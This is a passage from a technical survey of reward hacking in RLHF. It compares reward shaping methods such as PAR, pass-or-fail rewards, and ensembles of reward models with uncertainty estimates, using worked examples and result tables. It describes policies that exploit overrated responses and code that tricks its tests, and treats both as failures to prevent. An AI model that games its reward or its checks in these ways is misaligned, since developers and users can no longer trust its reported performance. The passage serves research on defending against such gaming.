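Under the Bradley–Terry model, applying a sigmoid to the new response's reward minus the reference response's reward gives the predicted probability that a judge would prefer the new response. The sigmoid is steepest where the two rewards are equal, so training concentrates on moving responses from less likely to be preferred than the reference to more likely.

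Fu and colleagues found some evidence for treating high scores this way. When they compared predicted probabilities with an outside judge's verdicts, the two rose together at first, but the relationship weakened above a predicted probability of about 0.8, which corresponds to a lead of only 1.4 points.

#### How long the protection lasts

Applying the sigmoid to the three-answer example, with an ordinary answer as the reference, turns the scores 0, 2 and 6 into 0.5, 0.881 and 0.998. Exploits led good answers by 4 points before and now lead by 0.117. The exponential tilt then gives these results:

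| λ | Good answers | Exploits | Expected gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19.0% | 0.2% | 0.37 |
| 0.1 | 81.0% | 2.6% | 1.54 |
| 0.05 | 90.2% | 9.4% | 1.52 |
| 0.02 | 22.4% | 77.6% | −1.88 |
| 0.005 | 0.0% | 100.0% | −3.00 |

The sigmoid shrinks the whole reward scale, so the values of λ for the shaped and raw rewards are not comparable, but the peak gold rewards are. The shaped reward reaches a peak gold reward of about 1.68, near λ = 0.07. This is a real improvement, since the raw reward reaches at most 0.44 for any choice of λ.

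Exploits still have the highest score after reshaping, so strong enough optimisation finds them. Wang and colleagues also argue in their survey of reward hacking that reshaping cannot withstand excessively aggressive optimisation and needs a limit on how far the policy moves.

The last row of the table uses the KL weight from Fu and colleagues' main experiments. At that weight, the theoretical best policy in the example is worthless with or without the sigmoid. If real reward models have exploits of this kind, PAR's success must come from how training proceeds and from stopping before it converges. The sigmoid shrinks the exploit's lead over a good answer from 4 points to 0.117, so policy-gradient training reinforces the exploit only slightly more than the good answer, rather than much more.

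#### The effect on the critic

Bounding the reward also makes it easier for PPO's critic to predict. If raw scores vary widely and drift upwards, the critic's predictions can be very inaccurate, which can distort the updates that depend on them.

Fu and colleagues support this with a bound. Let G be the return, the discounted sum of all rewards from some token onwards. If every reward along the way is smaller than 1 in size, which also requires a small KL weight, then

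Var(G) ≤ 1/(1 − γ)².

The proof bounds the sum's absolute value by 1/(1 − γ), then uses the fact that a quantity confined to an interval has a variance of at most a quarter of the interval's width squared. The resulting bound is very loose in practice. It is 1,000,000 for γ = 0.999, the value used in the paper's experiments, and infinite for γ = 1. A more useful bound comes from PAR's score arriving only once. Apart from the KL terms, the return lies between 0 and 1, so its variance is at most 1/4.

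The critic loss was smaller and steadier with PAR, but part of the reduction comes from scale, since squared errors shrink when the predicted quantities do. The training runs are better evidence of PAR's benefit. When Gemma2-9B was trained with PPO on the raw reward, the proxy reward rose while quality fell from about step 1,500 to step 2,500, which is reward hacking. Soon afterwards the proxy reward also collapsed, and the policy's win rate fell to zero. This second decline points to unstable training, because the policy got worse even as measured by the proxy. PAR prevented the collapse.

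#### The comparison

The main comparison used Gemma2-2B as the starting point for both the policy and the reward model. Filtering UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, left about 33,000 examples. The reward model predicted about 70% of held-out preferences correctly. Fu and colleagues ran PPO for one epoch over the prompts with a KL weight of 0.005, then had DeepSeek-V3 judge the policies on AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard set of instructions. The length-controlled win rate is the share of comparisons a policy wins after correcting for judges' preference for long answers.

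| Method | What it does | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| PAR | Applies a sigmoid to the centred score | 70.8% |
| Min-max | Rescales the score linearly | 67.0% |
| Weight-averaged reward models | Averages the weights of five reward models | 60.7% |
| Log-sigmoid | Applies a log-sigmoid to the centred score | 47.6% |
| Unshaped reward | Leaves the score unchanged | 0.1% |

A win rate of 0.1% means that the unshaped policy had broken down completely. When asked for presentation slides, a policy trained this way replied with a string of technical and aerospace terms that had almost no meaning. The difference between the first and last rows therefore measures how well PAR prevented this breakdown, not how much it improved a working policy.

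Min-max came within 4 points of PAR, even though a linear rescaling with fixed constants can only change the effective KL weight λ. The sigmoid also changes this weight, because its slope is at most 1/4. With λ fixed, it therefore strengthens the KL penalty at least fourfold relative to the reward. Fu and colleagues found that a larger KL penalty also helped the unshaped baseline, which suggests that some of the gap in the table comes from using the same λ for every method.

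During a second epoch of training, however, the win rates of min-max and the weight-averaged models fell, while PAR's stayed high. Since min-max also shrank the reward scale, this result suggests that PAR's advantage comes from the shape of the sigmoid.

The log-sigmoid's poor result is harder to explain from the theory, because in the three-answer example it does slightly better than the sigmoid, with an expected gold reward of 1.78 at λ = 0.1. The most likely reason is that the log-sigmoid has no lower bound, so very bad responses get very low rewards, which makes the critic's targets more variable.

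Centring mattered as much for PAR as in the earlier work on the log-sigmoid. A sigmoid of the raw score did substantially worse than PAR. One reference response worked about as well as ten, so PAR requires generating only one more response per prompt and scoring it with the reward model.

#### Where PAR adds little

PAR did little to raise peak quality, measured by the best checkpoint in each run. Its main benefit is keeping quality high for longer, so a developer who stops training a little late loses less. The shaped reward also levels off while quality is high, which gives a rough signal for when to stop.

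PAR's benefit depended on the algorithm. Under A2C, a simpler relative of PPO that also uses a critic, the unshaped Gemma2-2B policy fell to a win rate of 40%, while the policy trained with PAR stayed near 74%. Under GRPO, which has no critic, both Gemma policies were stable. With Llama3.1-8B and GRPO, the unshaped policy's win rate fell from about 68% to 52%. With PAR it also fell, but only to about 62%, so PAR slowed the reward hacking but did not stop it.

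One possible reason is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which undoes PAR's shrinking of the scale. PAR still changes the relative spacing of the scores. The earlier group with scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6 had adjusted scores of −1.1, −0.5, 0 and 1.6. Applying PAR first, with a reference score of 1, changes these to −1.5, −0.2, 0.6 and 1.2. The top response loses some of its advantage, which is useful if it is an exploit. But if all four responses score at least 5 points above the reference, their PAR scores differ by less than 0.007. GRPO then stretches those differences back to full size, with adjusted scores from −1.6 to 1.0.

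Some models had no clear need for shaping. Qwen3-4B-Base showed no sustained reward hacking under any of the algorithms, and under GRPO the unshaped reward finished slightly ahead, at about 84% against 81%. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, reached about 74% on Llama3.1-8B, compared with 62% for PAR with GRPO. All the data came from dialogue, where DPO already does well.

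The judges were mostly language models. In a small check, two of the authors compared the same 200 pairs of responses. One preferred the PAR policy's response in 70.0% of pairs and the other in 71.5%, close to the 68.5% from the automatic judge, GPT-5-nano. The two authors agreed with each other on 78% of the pairs.

PAR also leaves the reward model's bias toward spurious features in place. If padding adds 1 point to every response's raw score, a padded answer still scores higher than an otherwise identical one. The advantage shrinks for responses that already score well: padding adds 0.23 to the shaped reward of an answer level with the reference, but 0.01 to that of an answer 4 points above it. Removing the bias requires changing the reward model, for example by training a separate output for length, as the ODIN method does, or by deleting a bias direction from the model's internal activations.

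### Best-of-N ignores the shape of the score

None of these transforms helps best-of-N with a single reward model, because best-of-N uses only the order of the scores. A strictly increasing function preserves that order, so the same response wins. Centring doesn't change the order either, because all N responses answer the same prompt and share the same r_ref. In the three-answer example, best-of-1,000 still picks an exploit 63% of the time after the sigmoid.

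Clipping can change the result because it is not strictly increasing. With a cap of 2, good answers and exploits get the same score. If ties are broken at random, best-of-1,000 returns an exploit only about 1% of the time. As before, the cap has to be in the right place.

Transforming rewards can also change which response is selected when the score is a sum. In the earlier example with helpfulness and harmlessness, the two responses had equal raw totals, but the balanced one had a higher log-sigmoid total. In best-of-N experiments with up to 191 samples, Wang and colleagues found that summing log-sigmoid rewards produced more responses that improved on both properties than the best weighted sum of raw rewards did. Transforming a reward before subtracting a length penalty can also change the selection, because it changes the reward's scale relative to the penalty.

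### Rewards that are already bounded

Much recent training for mathematics and programming uses a pass-or-fail check in place of a reward model. A response scores 1 if the final answer matches or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. Heavy tails are impossible here, and a transform has almost nothing to work on. Any increasing function f of such a reward takes only two values, so it is the same as

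f(0) + [f(1) − f(0)] · r,

which is a linear rescaling. It changes the effective λ and nothing else, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation removes even that. A program that tricks its tests and a program that solves the problem both score 1, and no transform of the score can separate them.

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, showed that popular algorithms with pass-or-fail rewards each maximise some increasing transform of p, the probability that the model answers a question correctly. The basic policy-gradient method maximises p itself. Training only on correct samples comes close to maximising log p, and an idealised version of GRPO maximises 2 arcsin √p. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proves the same GRPO result.

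On a single question, these functions all have the same maximum, but across many questions they weight improvements differently. The slope of GRPO's function is 1/√(p(1 − p)), so a small gain on a question with a 1% success rate counts about five times as much as the same gain at 50%. For log p the ratio is 50. Davis and Recht saw no reason to prefer any of them to plain p, and compared the decision to choosing between two standard losses for classification. A sufficiently flexible model would end up answering every question correctly with any of these functions.

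Bounding the reward can even hinder learning when success is rare. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares two rewards for a chain of reasoning: the probability that the model then gives the reference answer, and the logarithm of that probability. If the probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.001, the first reward grows by 0.0009 and the second by 2.3. A model that starts with almost no chance of success therefore learns almost nothing from the first, bounded reward. When success is already common, the two rewards should behave similarly.

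Shaping can improve a pass-or-fail reward by adding new information, particularly where the check is unreliable. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) tested automatic checkers on 750 answers to mathematics problems that are hard to verify. One widely used checker accepted only 38.6% of the correct answers. A reward model for mathematics, set to a low threshold, accepted 91.7% of the correct answers but also 46.4% of the wrong ones.

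Their method, HERO, uses the checker to sort each prompt's responses into two groups and the reward model to rank responses within each group. Min-max scaling puts the scores of rejected responses between −α and α and those of accepted responses between 1 − β and 1 + β. If α + β is less than 1, the ranges don't overlap, so a rejected response can't score higher than an accepted one. On hard-to-verify tests, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with HERO scored 66.3, compared with 57.1 when trained with the checker alone and 54.6 with the reward model alone. HERO also gives more weight to prompts on which the reward model's scores vary widely, so the bounds don't account for the whole gain.

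The bounds protect less when the checker rejects every response. The model would learn nothing from such a group under a plain pass-or-fail reward, but HERO trains it to imitate the rejected response that the reward model scores highest. This is useful if that response is nearly right or the checker is wrong, but if the response is merely persuasive, training reinforces the reward model's error. Narrowing the range would not reduce this effect if rewards were divided by the group's standard deviation, as in GRPO, because the division cancels out the range's width.

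*ConfClip* (2025) reports a similar problem with a different addition to the reward. It grades each answer by the model's confidence, so that confident correct answers score highest and confident mistakes score lowest. On hard problems, where most of a group's answers were wrong, the least confident mistakes scored above the group's average. Training therefore reinforced them, and the model drifted towards low-confidence wrong answers. *ConfClip* clips the rewards to a narrower range, which limits how strongly an update can push the model in that direction.

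## Combining several reward models into one score

When a single reward model overrates a response, its score alone does not show the error. Reshaping the score can limit the extra reward for a response that exploits the error, but that response usually still scores highest. If several reward models score the same response and only one rates it highly, the high score is probably a mistake, and a combined score can give it less weight.

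### Four ways to combine scores

Developers usually build an ensemble from several copies of one pretrained model. Each copy gets a new output layer with different random starting weights and trains on the same preference pairs in a different order. Every copy scores each response, and a fixed rule combines the scores into one number. The rule can take the mean, the median, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. The last two rules are pessimistic because they lower a response's score when the copies' scores for it differ, which is a sign of uncertainty.

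Suppose five reward models score an exploit 6, −1, 0, −2 and 1, and score a good answer 2.2, 1.9, 2.0, 1.8 and 2.1. The exploit's mean score is 4/5 = 0.8. The scores' squared distances from that mean average 7.76, so the standard deviation is about 2.79.

| Rule | Exploit | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| First model alone | 6 | 2.2 |
| Mean | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Median | 0 | 2.0 |
| Minimum | −2 | 1.8 |
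| Mean minus one standard deviation | −1.99 | 1.86 |

The first model alone would choose the exploit, but all four rules choose the good answer. The mean gives the weakest protection, because it would also choose the exploit if the first model scored it above 12. Raising that score would not change the median or the minimum. The penalised mean would keep falling, because each extra point from the first model adds 0.2 to the mean and almost 0.4 to the standard deviation.

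The rules also differ in how many models must overrate the exploit before they fail. If the overestimates are large enough, the median and the mean minus one standard deviation both fail once three of the five models overrate it. The minimum withstands overestimates unless all five models make them, but it can also fail when a single model underrates the good answer. If the fourth model wrongly scored the good answer −3, the minimum would choose the exploit, while the other three rules would still choose the good answer.

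### Putting the scores on a common zero

These comparisons only make sense if all five models' scores have the same zero point, but Bradley–Terry training leaves an arbitrary constant C(x) in each model's scores, which can differ by model and prompt. If the first model's constant for this prompt were 10 points lower, its scores would be −4 for the exploit and −7.8 for the good answer.

The exploit now has a higher minimum than the good answer, −4 compared with −7.8. It also has a higher mean minus one standard deviation, about −2.9 compared with −3.9. Both of these combined scores mostly reflect an arbitrary offset. The good answer still has the higher mean, because the offset lowers both means by 2 points.

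One solution is to subtract each model's score for a reference response from its other scores, as PAR does with a single model. This introduces the model's error on the reference response, but averaging over several references reduces that error.

Another solution acts during training. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating reward uncertainty, adds a penalty proportional to

(r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))²

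to the loss, a technique it takes from Eisenstein and colleagues. The penalty pulls the midpoint of each pair's scores towards zero. *RewardUQ* describes this step as crucial and often overlooked, because without it the models can appear to disagree when only their constants differ.

### The first tests on language models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues ran the first study of ensembles as a remedy for reward hacking in language models, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). They followed Gao and colleagues' design, using open models. A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences supplied the gold reward and labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 instructions. To imitate disagreement among human judges, Coste and colleagues also made a version of the data with 25% of the labels flipped. They trained ensembles of five proxy reward models, at sizes from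 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and optimised a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against them.

"Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization" compares three ways to combine the models' scores: the mean, the minimum (which it calls worst-case optimisation), and uncertainty-weighted optimisation, which subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean. Because variance is the square of the standard deviation, doubling the standard deviation of the scores quadruples the penalty.

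With best-of-N and 44-million-parameter reward models, all three rules raised the final gold reward over the average single model by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the gold reward under the mean still peaked and then declined as N grew towards 12,500, but it did not decline under either pessimistic rule.

The percentages depend on the gold model's arbitrary zero point, so win rates are easier to interpret. In the noisy case behind the 75% figure, each rule beat a single reward model on only about 58% of comparisons. The gap was wider for the largest models. The next table gives win rates against single reward models of the same size, all trained on noisy labels.

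| Reward model size | Optimisation | Mean | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | Best-of-12,500 | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| 7 million | PPO | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | Best-of-12,500 | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| 1.3 billion | PPO | 56.2% | 63.1% |

In best-of-N sampling, most of the benefit comes from averaging the reward models' scores. Pessimism adds more under PPO, although the PPO win rates varied by 3 to 4 points depending on which single model was the opponent.

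Without a KL penalty, PPO eventually reduced the gold reward even under the pessimistic rules, though by less than with a single model. A KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented the decline without noticeably reducing quality. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which considerably limited the policy's improvement. In a longer run of 10,000 steps with noisy labels, the gold reward under the ensembles stayed close to its peak.

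Disagreement between the models helps explain why pessimism worked. When PPO trained on the mean score with noisy labels, the variance of the five scores grew about 2.5-fold, which suggests that the policy found responses that only some of the models overrated. With the variance penalty, the variance grew by about 20%. Four models worked almost as well as five, but three did noticeably worse.

Coste and colleagues flipped labels at random. This favours ensembles, because random mistakes do not push every model towards the same spurious feature. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

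### How much pessimism

The formula with which Hahami and colleagues connect these rules also gives some guidance on how strong the penalty should be. They imagine an adversary who can shift weight towards the models with the lowest scores, but pays a KL charge for departing from equal weights. With k models and a charge of weight τ, the response's score becomes

−τ log[(1/k) Σ exp(−rᵢ/τ)].

A very large τ keeps the weights equal and gives the mean, while a τ close to zero gives the minimum. The exploit in the example scores about 0.45 at τ = 10, −0.83 at τ = 1 and −1.27 at τ = 0.5.

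If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula reduces to the mean minus the variance divided by 2τ, which is Coste and colleagues' variance penalty. For the exploit at τ = 1, this gives 0.8 − 3.88 = −3.08, lower than all five models' scores. Most of the variance comes from the single score of 6, but because a normal distribution is symmetrical, the formula penalizes the response as if equally extreme low scores were just as likely. This mistake is harmless here because the response is bad, but a good answer that one model scored unusually highly would be penalized in the same way.

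Hahami and colleagues suggest setting τ equal to λ, the weight of the KL penalty, so that developers would not have to tune the variance penalty separately. They did not test this default in training. For λ = 0.01, the penalty would be 50 times the variance, whereas Coste and colleagues used 0.1 times the variance in one of their PPO experiments with that KL weight. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that a freely tuned weight may compensate for poor uncertainty estimates. With five models and normally distributed scores, the typical error in the estimated variance is about 71% of its true value.

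### Cheaper ways to get several opinions

Running several full reward models takes a lot of compute. Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, found that an ensemble of four took four times as long to train and to score responses as a single model. Researchers have tried to reduce the compute needed by averaging the models' weights, sharing most of the network between them, or estimating uncertainty from one model.

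#### Averaging the weights

In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) train several reward models and average their weights, so only one model has to be run. Averaging would normally ruin a neural network, because two networks can compute similar functions with very different weights. It works here because the reward models come from the same pretrained model. Ramé and colleagues checked that any weighted average of two fine-tuned reward models had an accuracy at least as high as the same weighted average of their accuracies. They made the models differ by varying the data order, the learning rate, the dropout rate and the checkpoint from which training started.

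On summarisation, a policy trained with WARM won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with a single reward model, according to an automatic judge. Averaging more models, up to ten, raised the peak of the gold reward and delayed its collapse. Ramé and colleagues argue that averaging keeps the features every run learned and weakens what each run memorised from mislabelled examples.

The same argument suggests that averaging would also keep a spurious feature that every run learned. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) tested WARM and two other robust reward models in a setting where all three scored biased responses above unbiased ones. Under PPO, the share of biased responses rose with all three, but much faster with WARM. WARM also did worse than PAR in Fu and colleagues' comparison of shaping methods.

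Weight averaging produces one score instead of several, so it can't take the minimum or penalise disagreement. If the models differ only in a linear output layer, averaging their weights gives exactly the mean of their scores. WARM is therefore closest to the mean, the least pessimistic of the rules.

#### Sharing most of the network

Another approach attaches several small output layers, called heads, to one large network. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) compared three linear heads on one 1.3-billion-parameter network with an ensemble of three separate models. Under PPO, both led to similar rewards from a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. The shared network needed one epoch of training, while the separate models were each trained for three.

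The heads share one network and use the same internal features, so their scores can differ only in how they weight those features. If the features do not represent what makes a response bad, no head can lower the score for that flaw.

Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use an ensemble whose members can differ throughout the network in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*. Each member uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the pretrained weights and learns a small correction to each chosen weight matrix, written as the product BA of two thin matrices. They train five sets of corrections to get five reward models. For Llama2-7B, this meant training only 1.25% as many parameters as the full model has.

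The members of ordinary LoRA ensembles turned out to be too alike. Their disagreement rose quickly early in training and then failed to separate good responses from those of an over-optimised policy. Zhai and colleagues therefore stacked the A matrices of all the members and trained them to increase the stacked matrix's nuclear norm. This norm is the sum of the matrix's singular values, and it is larger when the members' corrections point in different directions. Disagreement then rose more gradually as the policy moved away from the reference policy. On a dialogue dataset, accuracy was 68.5% for a single fully trained model, 71.0% for the ordinary LoRA ensemble and 72.0% for the diverse one.

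On summarisation, training on the diverse ensemble's mean score still produced clear reward hacking, which disappeared when Zhai and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the standard deviation. They warn that this penalty can be too conservative about good responses that are slightly unusual. The adapter ensemble saves memory, but every response still has to pass through every adapter, and the nuclear norm adds training time.

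#### Uncertainty from one model's last layer

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, do without an ensemble. A reward model's last step multiplies a list of internal features, the embedding e(x, y), by a list of learned weights φ. If the preference data contained few responses with embeddings like the new one, those data say little about the weights that determine its score. Zhang and colleagues summarise the training data in a matrix, M = κI + Σ e eᵀ, where the sum runs over all the training responses and κ is a small constant. The uncertainty of a new score is

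b √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e),

where b sets the overall width of the range.

For example, suppose embeddings have two dimensions, κ is 1, and 99 training responses all have the embedding (1, 0). M then has 100 and 1 on its diagonal. A new response with the embedding (1, 0) has an uncertainty of 0.1b, while one with the embedding (0, 1) has an uncertainty of b. The calculation is fast because M⁻¹ can be computed in advance.

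Their training method, AdvPO, looks for a policy that does well under the worst plausible weights φ. Let g be the average embedding of the policy's responses minus that of a set of reference responses. The policy's average lead over the references, under the worst weights, is

φ̂ᵀg − b √(gᵀ M⁻¹ g),

where φ̂ contains the weights the reward model actually learned. This is less pessimistic than penalising responses one at a time. Separate penalties assume the worst weights for each response, even if no single set of weights could be the worst for all of them. In AdvPO, unfamiliar features that point in opposite directions can cancel in g, so the penalty mainly falls on directions in which the policy as a whole is drifting.

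Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 and human judges compare policies based on Llama-7B. On summarisation, AdvPO won 75% of comparisons with ordinary PPO and lost 18%. On dialogue, it won 31%, lost 20% and tied the rest. AdvPO's use of reference responses explains much of the summarisation result. When PPO had the same references, AdvPO won 55% of comparisons and lost 39%, and AdvPO without references lost 74% of comparisons with the full version.

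In a more direct test of the uncertainty estimate, both methods penalised each response separately. Uncertainty from the last layer of one 7-billion-parameter model beat disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter models by 64% to 26% on summarisation and by 39.5% to 31% on dialogue, but the larger model may also have given better scores.

AdvPO does not check the embedding itself. Its error bound assumes an infinitely wide network and attributes the reducible part of the error to the last layer's weights. An exploit with an embedding similar to that of a good answer would therefore have low estimated uncertainty and receive little penalty.

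#### Merging experts

UMM-RM (Fu and Xue, last revised October 2026) creates variety inside one reward model. It copies each feed-forward layer, one of the main components of a language model, into eight "experts". One expert processes every token, and a router chooses which of the other seven also process it. After training the model on preferences, Fu and Xue merge each set of experts into a single layer by taking a weighted average of their parameters. The expert that is always active counts for 75% of the average, and a short calibration on 1,000 preference pairs determines how the other seven share the rest. The merged model scores responses as fast as an ordinary reward model but takes about twice as long to train.

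In tests with TinyLlama-1.1B, a policy trained with the best merged model won 36.4% of comparisons against one trained with an ordinary reward model and lost 21.3%. Against a policy trained with the mean score of a four-model ensemble, it won 22.0% and lost 17.6%. Another merged version, which activated fewer experts during training, lost to the ensemble policy more often than it won. The merged model's gold reward still fell after peaking, whereas the unmerged model's generally kept rising when six experts were active besides the permanent one, so merging may remove some of the protection against reward hacking.

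The reward models in these tests were weak. The ordinary TinyLlama model predicted 44.6% of preferences on a helpfulness test, which is worse than guessing, and the best merged model reached 57.6%. An improvement over such a baseline is weak evidence of how merging would affect a strong reward model.

### Uncertainty-aware reward models in 2026

*RewardUQ* compared four of the designs that need less compute under the same conditions: several heads on one frozen network, LoRA ensembles, repeated scoring with random parts of the network switched off, and a Bayesian linear head. The Bayesian head uses nearly the same formula as AdvPO, but builds its matrix from differences between the embeddings of preferred and rejected responses. This suits preference data better, because a comparison gives no information about features that the two responses share.

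The comparison covered three preference datasets and models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, though the LoRA and random-switching methods were tested only up to 4 billion. The measure rewarded confident correct predictions and penalised confident mistakes. The Bayesian head did best in most settings but fell behind the multi-head ensemble on UltraFeedback.

The choice of starting model affected results more than the choice of method. The two designs that freeze the network did much better when that network was already a trained reward model, and they fell behind the other two when it was a general language model. *RewardUQ* concludes that most earlier studies could have improved their results by choosing a better starting model. It also reports diminishing gains from larger models, which it attributes to overconfidence.

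*RewardUQ* did not train any policies against these reward models. In Raychev and colleagues' experiments, higher accuracy did not reliably lead to better policies, and the same may be true of good uncertainty estimates on a fixed test set.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) tests its method in training, with GRPO. GRPO treats every score in a group as equally reliable, so one badly overrated response can dominate an update. The method estimates how uncertain each score is and uses that estimate to adjust how much each response counts. On three preference datasets, it reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary GRPO and with baselines that ignore uncertainty. The estimates come from conformal prediction, a technique that uses held-out data to choose ranges that contain the true value at a set rate. Its standard guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the held-out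 data, and a policy's responses become less like those data as training continues.

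## Why reward models in an ensemble make the same mistakes

Reward models in an ensemble are usually fine-tuned from the same pretrained model on the same preference data, so they often overrate the same responses. The more correlated their errors are, the less averaging their scores can help.

### What averaging leaves behind

Suppose each of n reward models makes an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two models have correlation ρ. The average error is the sum of the n errors divided by n. The variance of that sum contains n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ², so

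Var(average error) = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²]/n² = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n.

Adding models shrinks only the second term. With σ² = 1, the formula gives these variances:

| Correlation ρ | 1 model | 5 models | 25 models | Unlimited models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

If the errors of n reward models have equal variance and pairwise correlation ρ, averaging the models reduces error variance as much as averaging n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent models. When ρ is between 0 and 1, this effective number is always less than 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.4, five models are equivalent to about 1.9 independent models, and a thousand are equivalent to just under 2.5.

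*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) connects this formula to best-of-N sampling. If the error in the ensemble's average score has variance v and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the selected response's expected overestimate is at most √(2v log N), not counting any offset shared by all responses to the prompt. Five models with ρ = 0.8 lower this limit by only 8% compared with a single model, and increasing N from 16 to 27 cancels that reduction.

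Disagreement between the models is a poor measure of the error that remains in their average. Afrin and Shihab show that, after constant offsets are removed, the scores' expected variance around their own average is (1 − ρ)σ²(n − 1)/n, where n is the number of models, σ² is the variance of each model's error, and ρ is the correlation between the models' errors. For five models and σ² = 1, this is 0.80 at ρ = 0 and 0.16 at ρ = 0.8. This variance and the variance of the average error always add up to σ², so if two ensembles have equally noisy members, the one whose members agree more has the less reliable average.

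Scores alone cannot show whether the reward models in an ensemble share an error. If five models all give a response 3 points, its true quality may be 3 with no errors, or 0 with every model overrating it by 3. Telling these cases apart requires outside evidence, such as a known correct answer, or an assumption about how the errors arise.

### What a very large ensemble converges to

Monteiro Paes and colleagues show in Theorem 3 how shared errors affect the policy. They treat each reward model as an independent draw from a training recipe, such as a run with a new random seed. Let Rₙ be the average of n such reward models, and r̄ the average of all the reward models the recipe could produce. If the rewards are bounded, the gold reward of the best policy for Rₙ converges to that of the best policy for r̄ at a rate of 1/√n.

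The runs are independent, but r̄ includes any error that the recipe consistently produces. In the three-answer example, if every run gives exploits a score of 6, their average score is also 6. The best policy at λ = 1 then returns an exploit 20% of the time, whatever the size of the ensemble. If only one run in five scored exploits 6 and the others scored them −3, r̄ for exploits would be −1.2, and the best policy would return them less often than the reference policy does.

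The convergence can also be slow. The theorem rests on a bound for the difference in gold reward between the best policies for any two reward models r and s:

difference ≤ C · SD(g) · √E[(r − s)²].

The standard deviation of the gold reward and the expectation are both over the reference policy's responses. If all scores lie between −B and B, the constant C is at most exp(2B/λ)/λ. For B = 3, this bound is about 400 at λ = 1 and about 326,000 at λ = 0.5, so halving λ would require roughly 650,000 times as many reward models to keep the guarantee equally tight. The actual difference may be far smaller than the bound, but rare overestimates can make two nearly identical reward models produce very different policies.

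### Whether the pretrained model is to blame

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, found early evidence that the members of such ensembles are too similar. They built each ensemble from a single pretrained model, which had 417 million parameters in most experiments. Each member had a new final layer and was trained on a random half of the comparisons between summaries. They then used the members' disagreement to decide which comparisons to have labelled, picking one from each random set of 16. After 4,096 picks, the reward models were no more accurate than ones trained on randomly chosen comparisons.

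The selection method might have been at fault, so Gleave and Irving also tested whether disagreement between ensemble members tracked their error. They treated the preference probabilities from a model trained on the full dataset as the truth and measured the error of every prediction against them. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was at most 0.36. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were alike because they shared a pretrained model, and suggested pretraining several models separately.

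Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five models of each size differed only in their random seed, which changed the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for every task and size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing news summaries that are consistent with the article. The reward models for the news task learned from labels of whether one text follows from another, and those for the other two learned from human preferences.

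The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out data, with a standard deviation of less than 1 percentage point on the two preference tasks. They differed much more in which responses they selected. When two 3-billion-parameter models each chose the best of 64 summaries, they chose the same one 43% of the time if they shared a pretrained model and 26% if they did not.

When a 3-billion-parameter reward model was used to select the best of 64 summaries, the average score it gave rose from 0.67 to 2.88. Other reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model gave the selected summaries 2.63 on average, and reward models with different pretraining gave them 2.35. About half of the gap between 2.88 and 2.35 therefore appears only when the pretrained model changes, and an ensemble built on one pretrained model cannot detect that half of the error.

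#### Two kinds of ensemble

Eisenstein and colleagues compared single reward models with two kinds of five-member ensemble. In a fine-tuning ensemble, the members share a pretrained model and differ in their fine-tuning seeds. In a pretraining ensemble, each member starts from a different pretrained model. A larger T5 reward model, trained on the same preference data, compared the selected responses with ordinary responses from the reference policy. With 3-billion-parameter reward models and the mean score, the win rates were:

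| Reward models | Summaries, best-of-64 | Assistant dialogue, best-of-32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Fine-tuning ensemble | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Pretraining ensemble | 90.0% | 81.6% |

On summaries, the more varied pretraining ensemble gained more than twice as much over a single model as the fine-tuning ensemble did. How the rewards were combined mattered less. Taking the minimum or subtracting the standard deviation did slightly worse than the mean at this size, though both helped a little with the smallest reward models. A separate judge, a prompted PaLM 2 model that had not seen the preference data, also rated both kinds of ensemble above single models, but on dialogue its ratings showed no significant difference between the two kinds.

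The ensembles began to fail under reinforcement learning, which moved the policy much further from the reference policy than best-of-N did. The next table shows the average score the larger T5 model gave to summaries from policies trained on the mean reward.

| Reward models | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.03 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single, 220 million | −0.40 | −0.46 | −1.78 |
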